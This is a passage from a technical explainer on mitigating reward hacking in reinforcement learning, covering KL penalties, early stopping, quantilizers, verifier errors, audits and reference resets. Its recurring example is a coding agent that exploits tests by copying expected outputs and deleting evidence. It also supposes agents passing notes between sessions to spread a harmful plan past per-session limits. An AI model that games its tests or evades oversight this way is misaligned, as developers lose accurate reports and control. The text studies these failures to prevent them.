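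Chi-squared penalties mostly performed only slightly better than KL penalties, except in the tomato task. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on states alone gave the best result (−10.24), compared with −10.68 for the chi-squared version. Choosing the best weight after the fact also requires the true reward, which designers are assumed not to have, although chi-squared penalties seemed to work over a wider range of weights.

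### When no penalty weight works

A penalty weight has to be high enough to make the exploit unattractive and low enough to leave the intended improvement worthwhile. In the coding example, a wide range of KL penalty weights meets both conditions. Always solving the task honestly beats always cheating if β is above 0.066, and it beats the reference policy if β is below 0.50.

No penalty weight β works when honest solutions are nearly as rare as cheating. Suppose honest solutions make up only 0.02% of the reference policy's attempts on a harder task, while the exploit stays at 0.01%. Honest work beats cheating only if β is above 0.72, but it beats the reference policy only if β is below 0.12, so no value of β achieves both. With these scores, no value works once honest solutions fall below about 0.2% of attempts.

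Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, looked for such a range in four small gridworlds. In each, they trained a safe reference policy in a version without the exploit, a hacking policy on the faulty reward, and an ideal policy on the true reward. They then calculated whether any weight would rank the ideal policy above both others. They used two penalties on visited states and actions, KL and the square root of chi-squared, and two ways of turning the trained agents into policies. "Soft" policies choose better-rated actions more often, and "greedy" ones take the best-rated action except for occasional random moves. The table shows the percentage of ten training runs in which a suitable weight existed:

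| Policies and penalty | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Greedy, chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, where a switch makes worthless rocks appear very valuable, no run had a weight that worked for either the ordinary KL penalty or Laidlaw and colleagues' repair. However, the test only ranks three finished policies. Training with a penalty might find a fourth policy that improves on the reference without cheating. Laidlaw and colleagues aimed only for that, and they achieved it in their own tomato task.

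Opryshko and colleagues propose an alternative without a reference policy. Before learning from a new experience, their agent predicts how it would behave after further training with and without it. It discards the experience if including it would lead to behaviour with a lower reward under the agent's current estimate. In their tests, this method performed as well as training on the true reward, but the agent needs some initial data without exploits, and it won't reject an exploit that already scores well under its estimate.

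Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) accept that a KL penalty can produce a good language model from a flawed reward if the reference policy is good enough. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, they study settings without such a policy and use human comparisons to correct the reward instead.

He et al. keep the KL penalty but apply it only to some outputs. They train image generators, and one of their proxy scores measures how well a program can read the text in an image. Training without a penalty produces noisy, unrealistic images with legible text. In a toy version of the problem, a large penalty weight β kept the model from improving, while a small one let it collapse to a narrow range of outputs. Their method penalizes only outputs that the proxy ranks much higher than two other reward models do, and it periodically updates the reference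 policy. They report that penalizing about 10% of outputs is enough to prevent reward hacking. An exploit that scores highly on all three reward models would escape the penalty.

### Current use of KL penalties

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models were trained with a KL penalty. Reports from 2026 describe more varied practice, at least among smaller and more specialized models. Preventing exploits is only one of the reasons they give.

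*ReviewGuard* (2026), a model for assisting scientific peer review, uses a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 toward a frozen reference model, expressly to prevent overoptimization. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a model for catalyst research, also uses a KL penalty, to avoid damaged language, format changes and "exploitative outputs".

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a penalty in its GRPO comparison runs for stability. Without it, GRPO's errors increased during training when rewards were rare. But this penalty compares the model with a recent snapshot of itself, so it slows each update without tying the model to any trusted behaviour. Its weight is 0.04, or 0.001 for school mathematics problems. If scores ran from 0 to 1, the ceiling on amplification would be about 22,000 at a weight of 0.1 and e¹⁰⁰⁰ at 0.001, which is too high to limit anything in practice. These figures are a rough guide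 because GRPO usually rescales rewards.

*Aryabhata 2* (2026), a reasoning model for science and mathematics, drops the KL penalty because it requires a second copy of the model, and the two copies did not fit in the memory of the two available graphics processors. Training still clips how far each update can move the policy, but small moves can add up over many updates.

Even when developers report a KL penalty, their code may not implement it. Training programs estimate the divergence from samples, and the obvious estimate is the average of ln π(a) − ln D(a). If the program differentiates this estimate directly, the reference term vanishes, because D(a) doesn't depend on the parameters in training. The remaining gradient averages to zero over samples from the current policy, so the penalty has no effect on average, as *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025)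 explains. *CatalyticMLLM*'s published loss adds a version of this estimate averaged over the length of the answer, so its penalty pulls the model towards the reference only if the code computes the gradient differently.

According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), training for DeepSeekMath used another estimate, D(a)/π(a) − 1 − ln(D(a)/π(a)), which is never negative. Its average is the intended divergence, but differentiating it directly gives the gradient of KL(D‖π), the divergence in the opposite direction. The opposite divergence mainly penalizes the agent for abandoning what the reference policy does, and penalizes new behaviour less. If the coding agent raises the probability of its exploit to 47%, the intended divergence is 3.6 nats and the opposite one is 0.63.

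*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compares several versions of the penalty, all with a weight of 0.1, in training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The versions with correct gradients always gave higher accuracy than directly differentiating the DeepSeekMath-style estimate. Accuracy on mathematics is only weak evidence about exploits, but developers can correct the gradient without changing the reward, the reference policy or β.

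## Early stopping of training

Early stopping ends training before the model has moved very far from the reference policy, without changing the reward as a KL penalty does. It can help only if the true objective improves for a while before it falls, and if developers can tell roughly when the fall begins. Many experiments show this pattern, but the turning point is hard to detect because the proxy score keeps rising after it.

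### The rise and fall of the true objective

The classic measurement of this pattern is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. Having people judge answers throughout training would have been too expensive, so the researchers replaced them with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose scores defined how good an answer was. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

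The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, whose gold score they set to zero. The gold score closely followed one of two curves, depending on the method:

- Best-of-n sampling: d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

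The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gold score falls back to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d is roughly proportional to training time. If the gold score peaks at step 1,000, the model would therefore be no better than at the start by about step 2,700. Stopping at step 500 would lose 15% of the peak gain, while stopping at step 2,000 would lose 39%. A developer who is unsure when the peak will occur should therefore stop early rather than late, although the formula is unreliable very close to the start of training.

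A stronger KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier. But at any given divergence, the gold score was the same as in a run without a penalty, so the researchers described the penalty's effect as similar to early stopping. The penalized runs had higher proxy scores at the same divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The researchers warn that this result could be sensitive to their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so knowing a good stopping point for one method is little help in choosing one for the other.

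Some methods train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three of them, including the widely used direct preference optimization (DPO), on summarizing Reddit posts. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, again rose and then fell. Runs with a loose KL constraint did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The reinforcement learning curve above fitted these results well, though a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well.

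### How much optimization the data can support

A proxy that has learned from more human comparisons should withstand more optimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out how much more. They model the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They then prove that a method that learns from M comparisons and stays within K nats of the reference policy cannot raise the average true reward by more than

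σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is the smaller quantity, more optimization can help. Once K is well above ln(pM), further optimization cannot raise this limit and risks overoptimization, so they recommend a KL budget of about ln(pM). On this rule, doubling the number of comparisons justifies only 0.69 nats of extra divergence.

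The logarithm fits the earlier result that a budget of K nats is enough to make an event with a reference probability of e^(−K) certain. If K = ln M, that probability is 1/M, and M comparisons are unlikely to include anything much rarer. A larger budget lets the policy concentrate on answers unlike any in the proxy's training data.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy. For their smallest proxy, with 0.6 billion parameters, a curve based on √(ln M), which grows by only 40% over this range of M, explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, and its difference from the √(ln M) curve was not statistically significant for that proxy. The evidence for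 very slow growth is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the square root.

These experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training one. The bound also limits only the possible gain and doesn't describe how steeply the true reward falls after its peak.

### Why stopping at time t resembles a penalty of 1/t

In an idealized form of training, early stopping and a KL penalty are exactly equivalent. Suppose the log-probability of each behaviour grows at a rate equal to its proxy score minus the current average score. After a time t, the probability of behaviour a is

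π_t(a) = D(a) exp(t·r(a)) / Z_t,

where D is the reference policy, r is the proxy score and Z_t makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking the logarithm and differentiating confirms this, since t·r(a) contributes r(a) and the derivative of ln Z_t is the average score. The optimum under a KL penalty has the same form, with 1/β in place of t. Stopping at time t therefore gives the same policy as training to completion with β = 1/t.

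For the coding agent, whose exploit scores 1.5 and whose honest solutions score 1, training proceeds as follows:

| Time t | Equivalent β | Honest solution | Exploit | Fails the tests | Average proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20% | 0.01% | 79.99% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 64.8% | 0.09% | 35.1% | 0.65 |
| 6.5 | 0.15 | 98.1% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.083 | 83.2% | 16.8% | under 0.01% | 1.08 |
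| 15.2 | 0.066 | 50% | 50% | under 0.01% | 1.25 |
| 18 | 0.056 | 19.8% | 80.2% | under 0.01% | 1.40 |

The share of honest solutions peaks at t ≈ 6.5. The exploit overtakes honest work at t = 2 ln 2,000, or about 15.2, and by t = 18 the agent solves fewer tasks honestly than it did before training. The average proxy score rises throughout, and its curve does not show when the honest share starts to fall.

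Because of the equivalence, early stopping shares the weaknesses of a KL penalty. The ceiling on the amplification factor is e^(1.5t) with early stopping, so it grows about 4.5-fold with each extra unit of training time. The choice of when to stop also matters more, since a penalized run settles at its final policy while an unpenalized run passes through the same policy and keeps changing. However, developers can save checkpoints during a single run and compare them afterwards, which in this idealized setting is equivalent to testing many values of β. Real training follows this path only approximately, because a neural network cannot adjust the probability of each behaviour separately.

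### A stopping rule with a guarantee

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain the turning point geometrically and derive a rule for stopping before it. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. Each policy is then a point in a space with many dimensions, and the possible policies fill a shape with flat faces. A reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and a policy earns more reward the further it lies in that direction.

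Training at first moves straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the directions of the two are less than 90 degrees apart. When it reaches a face of the shape, it has to move along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, and this may lower the true reward. Similarly, once the dispatch program in the lorry example reached its load limit, it could gain only by swapping gravel for sand. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so a decline in the true reward becomes more likely as training continues.

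The stopping rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Let φ be the angle between the proxy and the direction in which training is currently moving. In the worst case, the true reward is at an angle of φ + θ from the direction of movement, and further training reduces the true reward if this angle exceeds 90 degrees, which happens when cos φ is less than sin θ. Developers can calculate cos φ by dividing the proxy's gain by the gain from moving the same distance straight in the proxy's direction. They should therefore stop training when this fraction drops below sin θ. If θ is 30 degrees, they stop when the proxy rises at less than half its maximum rate per unit of movement.

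If θ is an upper limit, the true reward will not have fallen by the time training stops. If the gain per unit of movement also declines steadily, which Karwowski and colleagues expect to be approximately true for most training methods, the rule selects the policy with the best worst-case reward on the training path. They also derive a penalty that finds the policy with the best worst-case reward among all policies, including those off the path.

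In small simulated environments with randomly drawn rewards, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments without the early-stopping rule. The rule prevented every such fall, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because the rule stops training as soon as any possible true reward within the angle might fall, even if most would keep rising.

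The coding agent shows how severe this caution can be. The angle between its proxy and its true objective is 79 degrees, even though their correlation under the reference policy is 0.9993. The correlation is high because the exploit is rare, which the angle ignores by giving all three behaviours equal weight. With θ = 79 degrees, the rule lets training continue only while the proxy rises at 98% or more of the full rate. The idealized training above starts at 66%, so the rule stops it immediately and leaves the honest share at 20%. Stopping at t = 6.5 instead would have raised that share to 98%.

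If developers set θ too low, the result can be as bad as not stopping at all. Estimating the angle requires either some access to the true reward or a good understanding of how inaccurate the proxy is. For a large model, measuring how often the policy takes each action in each state also takes a lot of compute and gives noisy results.

### Watching an outside measure

A simpler approach is to test the model at intervals on something that training doesn't reward, such as a separate benchmark, and to stop when its score declines. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, apply this idea to computing clusters that train many customers' models at once. Their rule ends a run after two consecutive declines in its evaluation score and keeps the best checkpoint. They compared it with simpler rules on a simulated cluster:

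| Rule for ending a run | Overoptimizing runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive evaluation declines | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Halfway through training | 100% | 64.5% |

These figures come from a simulator, not real training. The evaluation scores of overoptimizing runs peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell, while those of healthy runs kept rising apart from random noise. The test therefore shows that the rule can detect a decline in the evaluation score when there is one. Training loss was a poor guide because it levelled off at about the same time in both kinds of run.

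Rafailov and colleagues found that in DPO training, neither the loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs was closely related to the quality of the model's answers. Developers therefore need to measure quality separately, and to do so often. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, evaluating a model after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computation, while evaluating it after every 30% saved less than 1%.

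An outside evaluation also has to detect the exploit. If developers evaluate the coding agent with the same tests that supply its reward, its evaluation score will rise along with its proxy score.

### When a verifier rewards exploits

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyzes training in which the reward comes from an imperfect verifier, assumed to accept every correct output and also some exploits. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts an output, and let q be the fraction of accepted outputs that are exploits. The model then gives correct answers with probability p(1 − q), but training optimizes only p. If p rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 20% to 40%, the reward goes up although correct answers fall from 40% to 36%.

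In the idealized training above, as under a KL penalty, equal rewards would keep the hacked share on a task constant. In a neural network, all behaviours share the same parameters, so reinforcing one of them affects the others. Moya and colleagues write s_G, s_H and s_N for the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct answers, exploits and rejected outputs. Each gradient is the direction in which a change to the parameters raises that log-probability fastest. They prove that the hacked share grows exactly when

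(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

They call the product on the left "correctness-to-hack leakage". It is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour exploits over correct answers. For example, a coding agent might learn to read the test file before writing anything. This would help it solve the task, but might help it even more to copy the expected outputs.

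The term with q, called the "hack bias", is never negative. Exploits contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share of accepted outputs, so that share can grow faster as it gets larger. Negative leakage can outweigh this bias, especially while exploits are rare.

In small simulations, the best time to stop training depended on the share of accepted outputs that were exploits at the start, which the verifier cannot measure. When that share was 10%, the rate of correct answers rose throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. At 30%, the rate rose and then fell. At 50%, it fell from the beginning, so it was best not to train at all.

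### Why the training record gives no warning

Moya and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee detection of exploits from the training record alone, even if the record contains every prompt, output, verdict and gradient. Two training runs could have the same verifier and the same random choices, but in one, every output the verifier accepts is correct, while in the other, some are exploits. Since the verifier gives identical rewards, the model goes through identical updates and the records match. An alarm based on the record therefore goes off in both runs or in neither, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

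The same reasoning applies to early stopping. A stopping rule that uses only the record must end both runs at the same time, even if one should continue and the other should have ended much earlier.

Knowing that exploits exist doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a third run has the same record, but the correct answers and the exploits are swapped. Any update that makes exploits rarer in one run makes correct answers rarer in the other, so no adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer exploits without losing correct answers.

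A KL penalty cannot provide this guarantee, because it depends only on the current policy and the reference policy. It limits how far the exploit rate can move, but not in which direction. With a pass/fail reward and β = 1, this limit still allows the coding agent's exploit rate to change by up to 63 percentage points. Moya and colleagues also analyze a penalty that keeps the relative probability of two accepted answers near its reference value. If the probability of the correct answer relative to the exploit is already higher than under the reference policy, this penalty makes the exploit more common again.

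These results show that no guarantee can hold regardless of which accepted outputs are correct. They don't imply that every monitor or penalty fails on every task. For example, a reviewer who notices that a program returns stored test answers is using knowledge of the task that the verifier lacks, and that knowledge can rule out the alternatives on which the proof depends.

### Adding audits

Moya and colleagues use audits to check whether accepted outputs are correct. Their method calculates the update that would make audited exploits less likely, then removes the part that would change the overall acceptance rate. Every accepted output is either a correct answer or an exploit, so an update that reduces exploits without changing the acceptance rate must add an equal number of correct answers.

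If the audits cover all the exploits the model produces and the correction is stronger than the push towards exploits, exploits decline while correct answers increase. Auditing only some exploits can be enough if reducing those also reduces the rest. The correction has to stay effective as the model changes, because an audit from early in training may give little guidance later.

They tested this on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so copying the hint was an exploit. The table shows the results on test prompts after 20 rounds of training:

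| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Verifier only | 2.2% |
| With audits of a quarter of accepted outputs | 95.2% |
| With audits of all accepted outputs | 97.2% |

Without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the outputs. The large improvement is encouraging, but exploits were unusually easy to find in this experiment because they made up 30% of the examples from which the model first learned the task. For the original coding agent, about one accepted output in 2,000 is an exploit, so a small audit would probably find none.

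Audits can also help developers decide when to stop. In the idealized run, auditing 100 accepted programs would turn up about one exploit at t = 6.5, which is hard to distinguish from zero, and about 17 at t = 12. Developers would probably miss the exact peak but notice the problem well before the exploit overtook honest work.

### Postponing the turning point

Other methods try to make the good part of training last longer. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the main direction in which training had changed a model's weights by step 20 with the main direction by step 80. On a scale where 1 means an identical direction, the similarity averaged about 0.8 in a run without exploits and was about 0.2 lower in a run where the model learned one.

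Trusted-direction projection begins with a short period of supervised training on clean examples. It identifies the few directions in which this training changes the weights most (the number of directions is called the rank). During reinforcement learning, it discards the part of each update outside those directions. The clean examples provide information about correctness that a faulty verifier cannot.

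They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. Ordinary reinforcement learning was exploiting the loophole heavily within about 50 steps. With rank 1, the model didn't reach that stage within 400 steps, and with ranks 5 and 10 it held out until about step 200. The table shows the true reward, which they measured without the loophole:

| Method | Peak | After one epoch | After two epochs |
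|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Projection, rank 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, rank 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, rank 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Two methods that smooth the training process, including gradient regularization, also fell to zero by the end of the second epoch. But the peaks differ very little, so a developer who had stopped ordinary training at exactly the right moment would have kept most of the benefit. The main advantage of projection is therefore that the timing matters less. It is unclear how long this advantage lasts, because the batch size suggests that two epochs took only about 190 steps, and the higher-rank runs held out only until about step 200. Deng and colleagues describe the study as preliminary.

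Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, change the reward during training instead. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent outputs, looks for suspicious patterns that the reward model seems to reward, and writes at most one new penalty. A second model checks every output against the current list, and each match subtracts 0.5 points from the reward. A penalty leaves the list when the model being trained no longer triggers it.

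They trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on clinical counselling and, in a separate run, on creative writing. They judged quality with two outside benchmarks:

| Benchmark score | Reward model only | With evolving penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling (MindEval), peak | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counselling (MindEval), step 200 | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Writing (EQ-Bench), peak | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Writing (EQ-Bench), step 200 | 54.8 | 60.5 |

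Even perfectly timed early stopping would not have matched the new method here, because the new method's final scores are higher than the peak scores of ordinary training. Without penalties, about 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Neither habit would be a problem in a single answer, so a reviewer would have to compare many outputs to notice either one.

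This method automates the patching in Yudkowsky's heroin story, with a language model replacing the programmers. The language model wrote 20 penalties during the counselling run. Several of the most common patterns became much rarer but never disappeared, and benchmark scores in both tasks still ended below their peaks. Retraining the reward model on the patterns the method had found did not prevent new exploits either, and adding evolving penalties to the retrained model still improved the results.

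## How the limits weaken over many steps and repeated training

So far the coding agent has made one choice, a complete attempt at one task. Real agents make thousands of choices in a session, and developers often train, select and retrain the same model. A limit that is strict for each choice or each round of training can be very loose over the whole session or all the rounds combined.

### Quantilizing at every step

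The probability of a sequence of actions is the product of the probabilities of each action given the ones before it. An agent that quantilizes separately at every step can multiply each of these probabilities by up to 1/q, so over T steps it can multiply the probability of the whole sequence by up to (1/q)^T. With q = 0.1 and five steps, that is a factor of up to 100,000.

Suppose an exploit takes five steps, from opening the test file to deleting the evidence. The reference policy takes each next step one time in ten, so it completes the exploit one time in 100,000. If every step also ranks in the top tenth by proxy score, an agent that quantilizes step by step with q = 0.1 completes the exploit every time. An agent that quantilizes over complete attempts with the same q completes it at most one time in 10,000.

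Raising q at each step can restore the lower ceiling, but it leaves the agent little room to improve on the reference policy. To keep the total factor at 10, the agent needs q = 0.63 over five steps and q = 0.998 over a thousand. In the second case, it discards only the worst 0.2% of its options at each step, so it nearly imitates the reference policy.

Quantilizing over complete courses of action keeps the ceiling, but the number of possible courses grows exponentially with their length, and the benefit can be very small. If the coding agent attempts 10,000 unrelated tasks, the reference policy solves about 2,000 honestly, with a standard deviation of 40. The best 1% of such runs average about 2,107 solutions, so quantilizing whole runs with q = 1% raises the success rate from 20% to 21%. Quantilizing each task separately raises it to 99%. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers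 behave poorly in repeated games, and this dilemma is one way that can happen.

The dilemma disappears if each exploit does separate harm, because the total expected harm is then the sum of the expected harm from each task. Over the 10,000 tasks, the reference policy uses the exploit once on average and the task-by-task quantilizer uses it 100 times, the same 100-fold increase as for a single task. The factor compounds only when the harm depends on a combination of choices. For example, if damage required exploits in two particular tasks, the quantilizer would make it 10,000 times as likely.

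### Quantilal policies

The quantilal policy, a generalization of quantilization, applies this observation to finite Markov decision processes, which have a limited number of states and actions and in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Each state s has a known reward R(s) and an unknown, nonnegative penalty P(s). Designers assume that the penalty averages at most 1 under the reference policy σ, and a number η converts penalties into units of reward. The quantilal policy maximizes the average of R − ηP under the worst penalty that fits these conditions.

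Under the cost-independence assumption, the hidden cost is an average of penalties for separate states, and the penalty for a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there or what it does elsewhere.

Let Z_π(s) be the share of time that policy π spends in state s, giving less weight to later steps. An adversary does the most damage by putting the whole penalty on the state that π visits most often relative to σ. The quantilal policy therefore maximizes

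Σ Z_π(s)R(s) − η max_s [Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s)].

The last term is an amplification factor for time spent in a state rather than for a whole sequence of actions. In the five-step example, the state in which the exploit is complete would have a factor of 100,000 under step-by-step quantilization. Even with η = 0.001, the penalty would be 100 points, so the agent would avoid that state. When tasks are unrelated, the agent can instead quantilize each one separately. Laidlaw and colleagues also compare time spent in states, but their penalty averages the amplification factors, while this one takes the largest.

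With standard discounting, where each step counts a fixed fraction less than the one before, the agent needs only one rule per state and no memory of its history. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, the rule may have to randomize. The algorithm for finding it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It first uses linear programming to calculate the best guaranteed value. Then it goes through the actions in each state one at a time, using binary search to find the highest minimum probability it can impose on each action without lowering the guarantee.

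Polynomial time is of limited use for a language model. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows almost 10⁴⁷ texts of only ten tokens, and the algorithm requires as input the effect of every action in every state. Cost independence is also a serious restriction, because reading a password and sending an email may each be harmless alone but harmful in sequence. Designers can include earlier actions in the description of the state, but this makes the number of states grow even faster.

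### Adding up KL divergence

KL divergence accumulates by addition. The probability of a text y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log-ratio is a sum:

ln(π(y)/D(y)) = Σ ln(π(y_t | y_<t)/D(y_t | y_<t)),

where y_<t is everything before token t. Averaging both sides over texts that π writes gives the chain rule, which states that the divergence over a whole text is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. Replies from tools add nothing. A tool responds to a given command with the same probability under both policies, so its terms cancel. According to *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), penalizing divergence in every state is likewise equivalent to penalizing it over a whole trajectory, provided that later steps are not discounted.

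An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 100 nats over 10,000 tokens. That is enough to make an event certain even if its reference probability is e^(−100), or about 4 in 10⁴⁴. The coding agent's exploit requires 9.2 nats, which an agent could accumulate in 921 tokens.

Training programs usually apply the KL penalty at each token and add the reward at the end, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Adding up the token penalties gives the penalty for the whole answer. If the program averages them instead, without also dividing the reward by the length, the penalty becomes much weaker. With β = 0.1, the penalty for always using the exploit is 0.92 points when the token penalties are added, but only about 0.0001 when they are averaged over 10,000 tokens. The exploit earns 0.5 points more than honest work, so only the summed penalty is large enough to outweigh that advantage.

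### Per-token and whole-episode limits

If developers limit only the average divergence per token, the agent can behave normally almost all the time and use the entire allowance at one decisive moment. A hard cap on every token prevents this. With a cap of 0.01 nats, a choice that the reference policy makes one time in 10,000 can become at most about 38 times as likely, a probability of about 0.4%. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) uses a softer token-by-token control that weighs each token's expected gain in reward against its divergence from the base model. The paper describes this control as more restrictive than RLHF's sequence-level approach.

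A hard cap protects much less against an exploit that the agent has many chances to use. If a session offers the same exploit 1,000 times, the reference policy uses it at least once in 9.5% of sessions, while the capped agent could do so in about 98%.

A whole-episode limit covers both cases, but it also counts divergence that comes from doing better work. If the reference model solves a task honestly one time in five, always doing so takes ln 5, or 1.6 nats, and ten such tasks in one session take 16.1 nats. A limit that high would also let the agent always produce an event that occurs in only one in 9.8 million reference sessions. Developers who want a strict limit on disasters may therefore have to keep sessions short or accept less improvement.

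Whether a per-token limit or a total limit is better depends on the harm. A per-token limit is reasonable for a mildly bad habit, such as padding answers, because the damage grows with the amount of text. The total matters more when one action can do lasting damage, or when a brief change in behaviour sustains itself. Such a change sustained itself in the silent teacher trained by Cohen and colleagues, with a 20-nat budget that averaged less than 0.08 nats per token of conversation.

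Cohen and colleagues' theorem uses a stricter measure, the total divergence over the agent's lifetime under whatever observations make it largest. A budget that resets each session is looser, because an agent that can leave notes for its future sessions could spread a harmful plan across several of them without exceeding the budget in any one.

### Retries and stacked selection

Selection can continue after training without anyone thinking of it as optimization. A user who reruns an agent until the tests pass is doing a form of best-of-n sampling, so n runs can make an exploit up to n times as likely as in a single run.

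When developers select among a trained model's outputs, the ceilings on the amplification factor from training and from selection multiply. The coding agent trained with β = 0.25 uses the exploit in 0.34% of attempts, 34 times the reference rate. Best-of-100 sampling produces the exploit 1% of the time with the original reference policy and 29% of the time with the trained agent.

The actual factors multiply like this only if the later selection also favours the exploit. If a user just reruns the trained agent until it scores at least 1, the exploit makes up 0.37% of the accepted results, because honest solutions also reach that score.

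Developers may also select among whole training runs. Suppose one run in 50 produces a model that exploits the tests on every task and therefore has the highest proxy score. Keeping the best of ten runs selects such a model 18% of the time. A limit on how the finished model chooses its outputs does not account for this selection, because the model already samples from a distribution in which the exploit is common.

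KL limits combine less predictably. If the reference policy uses an exploit with a probability of one in 10,000, a model trained to within one nat of it can use the exploit about 16% of the time. If developers then make that model the new reference policy and allow another nat, the rate can reach 79%. Although each stage moved the model by only one nat, the final model is 6.8 nats from the original.

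### Resetting the reference policy

Some training methods deliberately move the reference policy so that the KL penalty doesn't hold the model back. He and colleagues update theirs periodically, for example. In an idealized case where training reaches the optimum each time, these resets are equivalent to a weaker penalty. Each round multiplies the current probability of behaviour a by exp(r(a)/β) and rescales, so after k rounds

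π_k(a) = D(a) exp(k·r(a)/β) / Z_k.

This is the optimum for a single round with penalty weight β/k. For the coding agent with β = 0.25, the rounds go as follows:

| Rounds | Equivalent β | Honest solution | Exploit | KL from latest reference (nats) | KL from original reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 92.9% | 0.34% | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 97.2% | 2.7% | 0.09 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 83.2% | 16.8% | 0.18 | 2.43 |
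| 4 | 0.063 | 40.2% | 59.8% | 0.47 | 5.48 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 8.3% | 91.7% | 0.26 | 8.29 |

After the first round, the model stays within half a nat of its latest reference, but the exploit still comes to dominate its behavior. Developers who reset the reference therefore also need to keep measuring divergence from the original policy.

### Why resets worked better than a weaker penalty

Real training doesn't necessarily follow this calculation. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared resets with single-stage training on summarizing Reddit posts. A larger "gold" reward model again supplied the true reward. One run used β = 0.3 and reset the reference every 200 steps, while the other used β = 0.06 throughout. By step 1,200, the proxy scores were similar, as the theory predicts, but the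 gold score was significantly higher with resets.

If both runs had reached the theoretical optimum, they would have produced the same policy and the same gold score. The difference must therefore come from the path that training took. The table shows how often the gold model preferred each model's summaries to the reference summaries:

| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
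|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| GRPO with a fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO with resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

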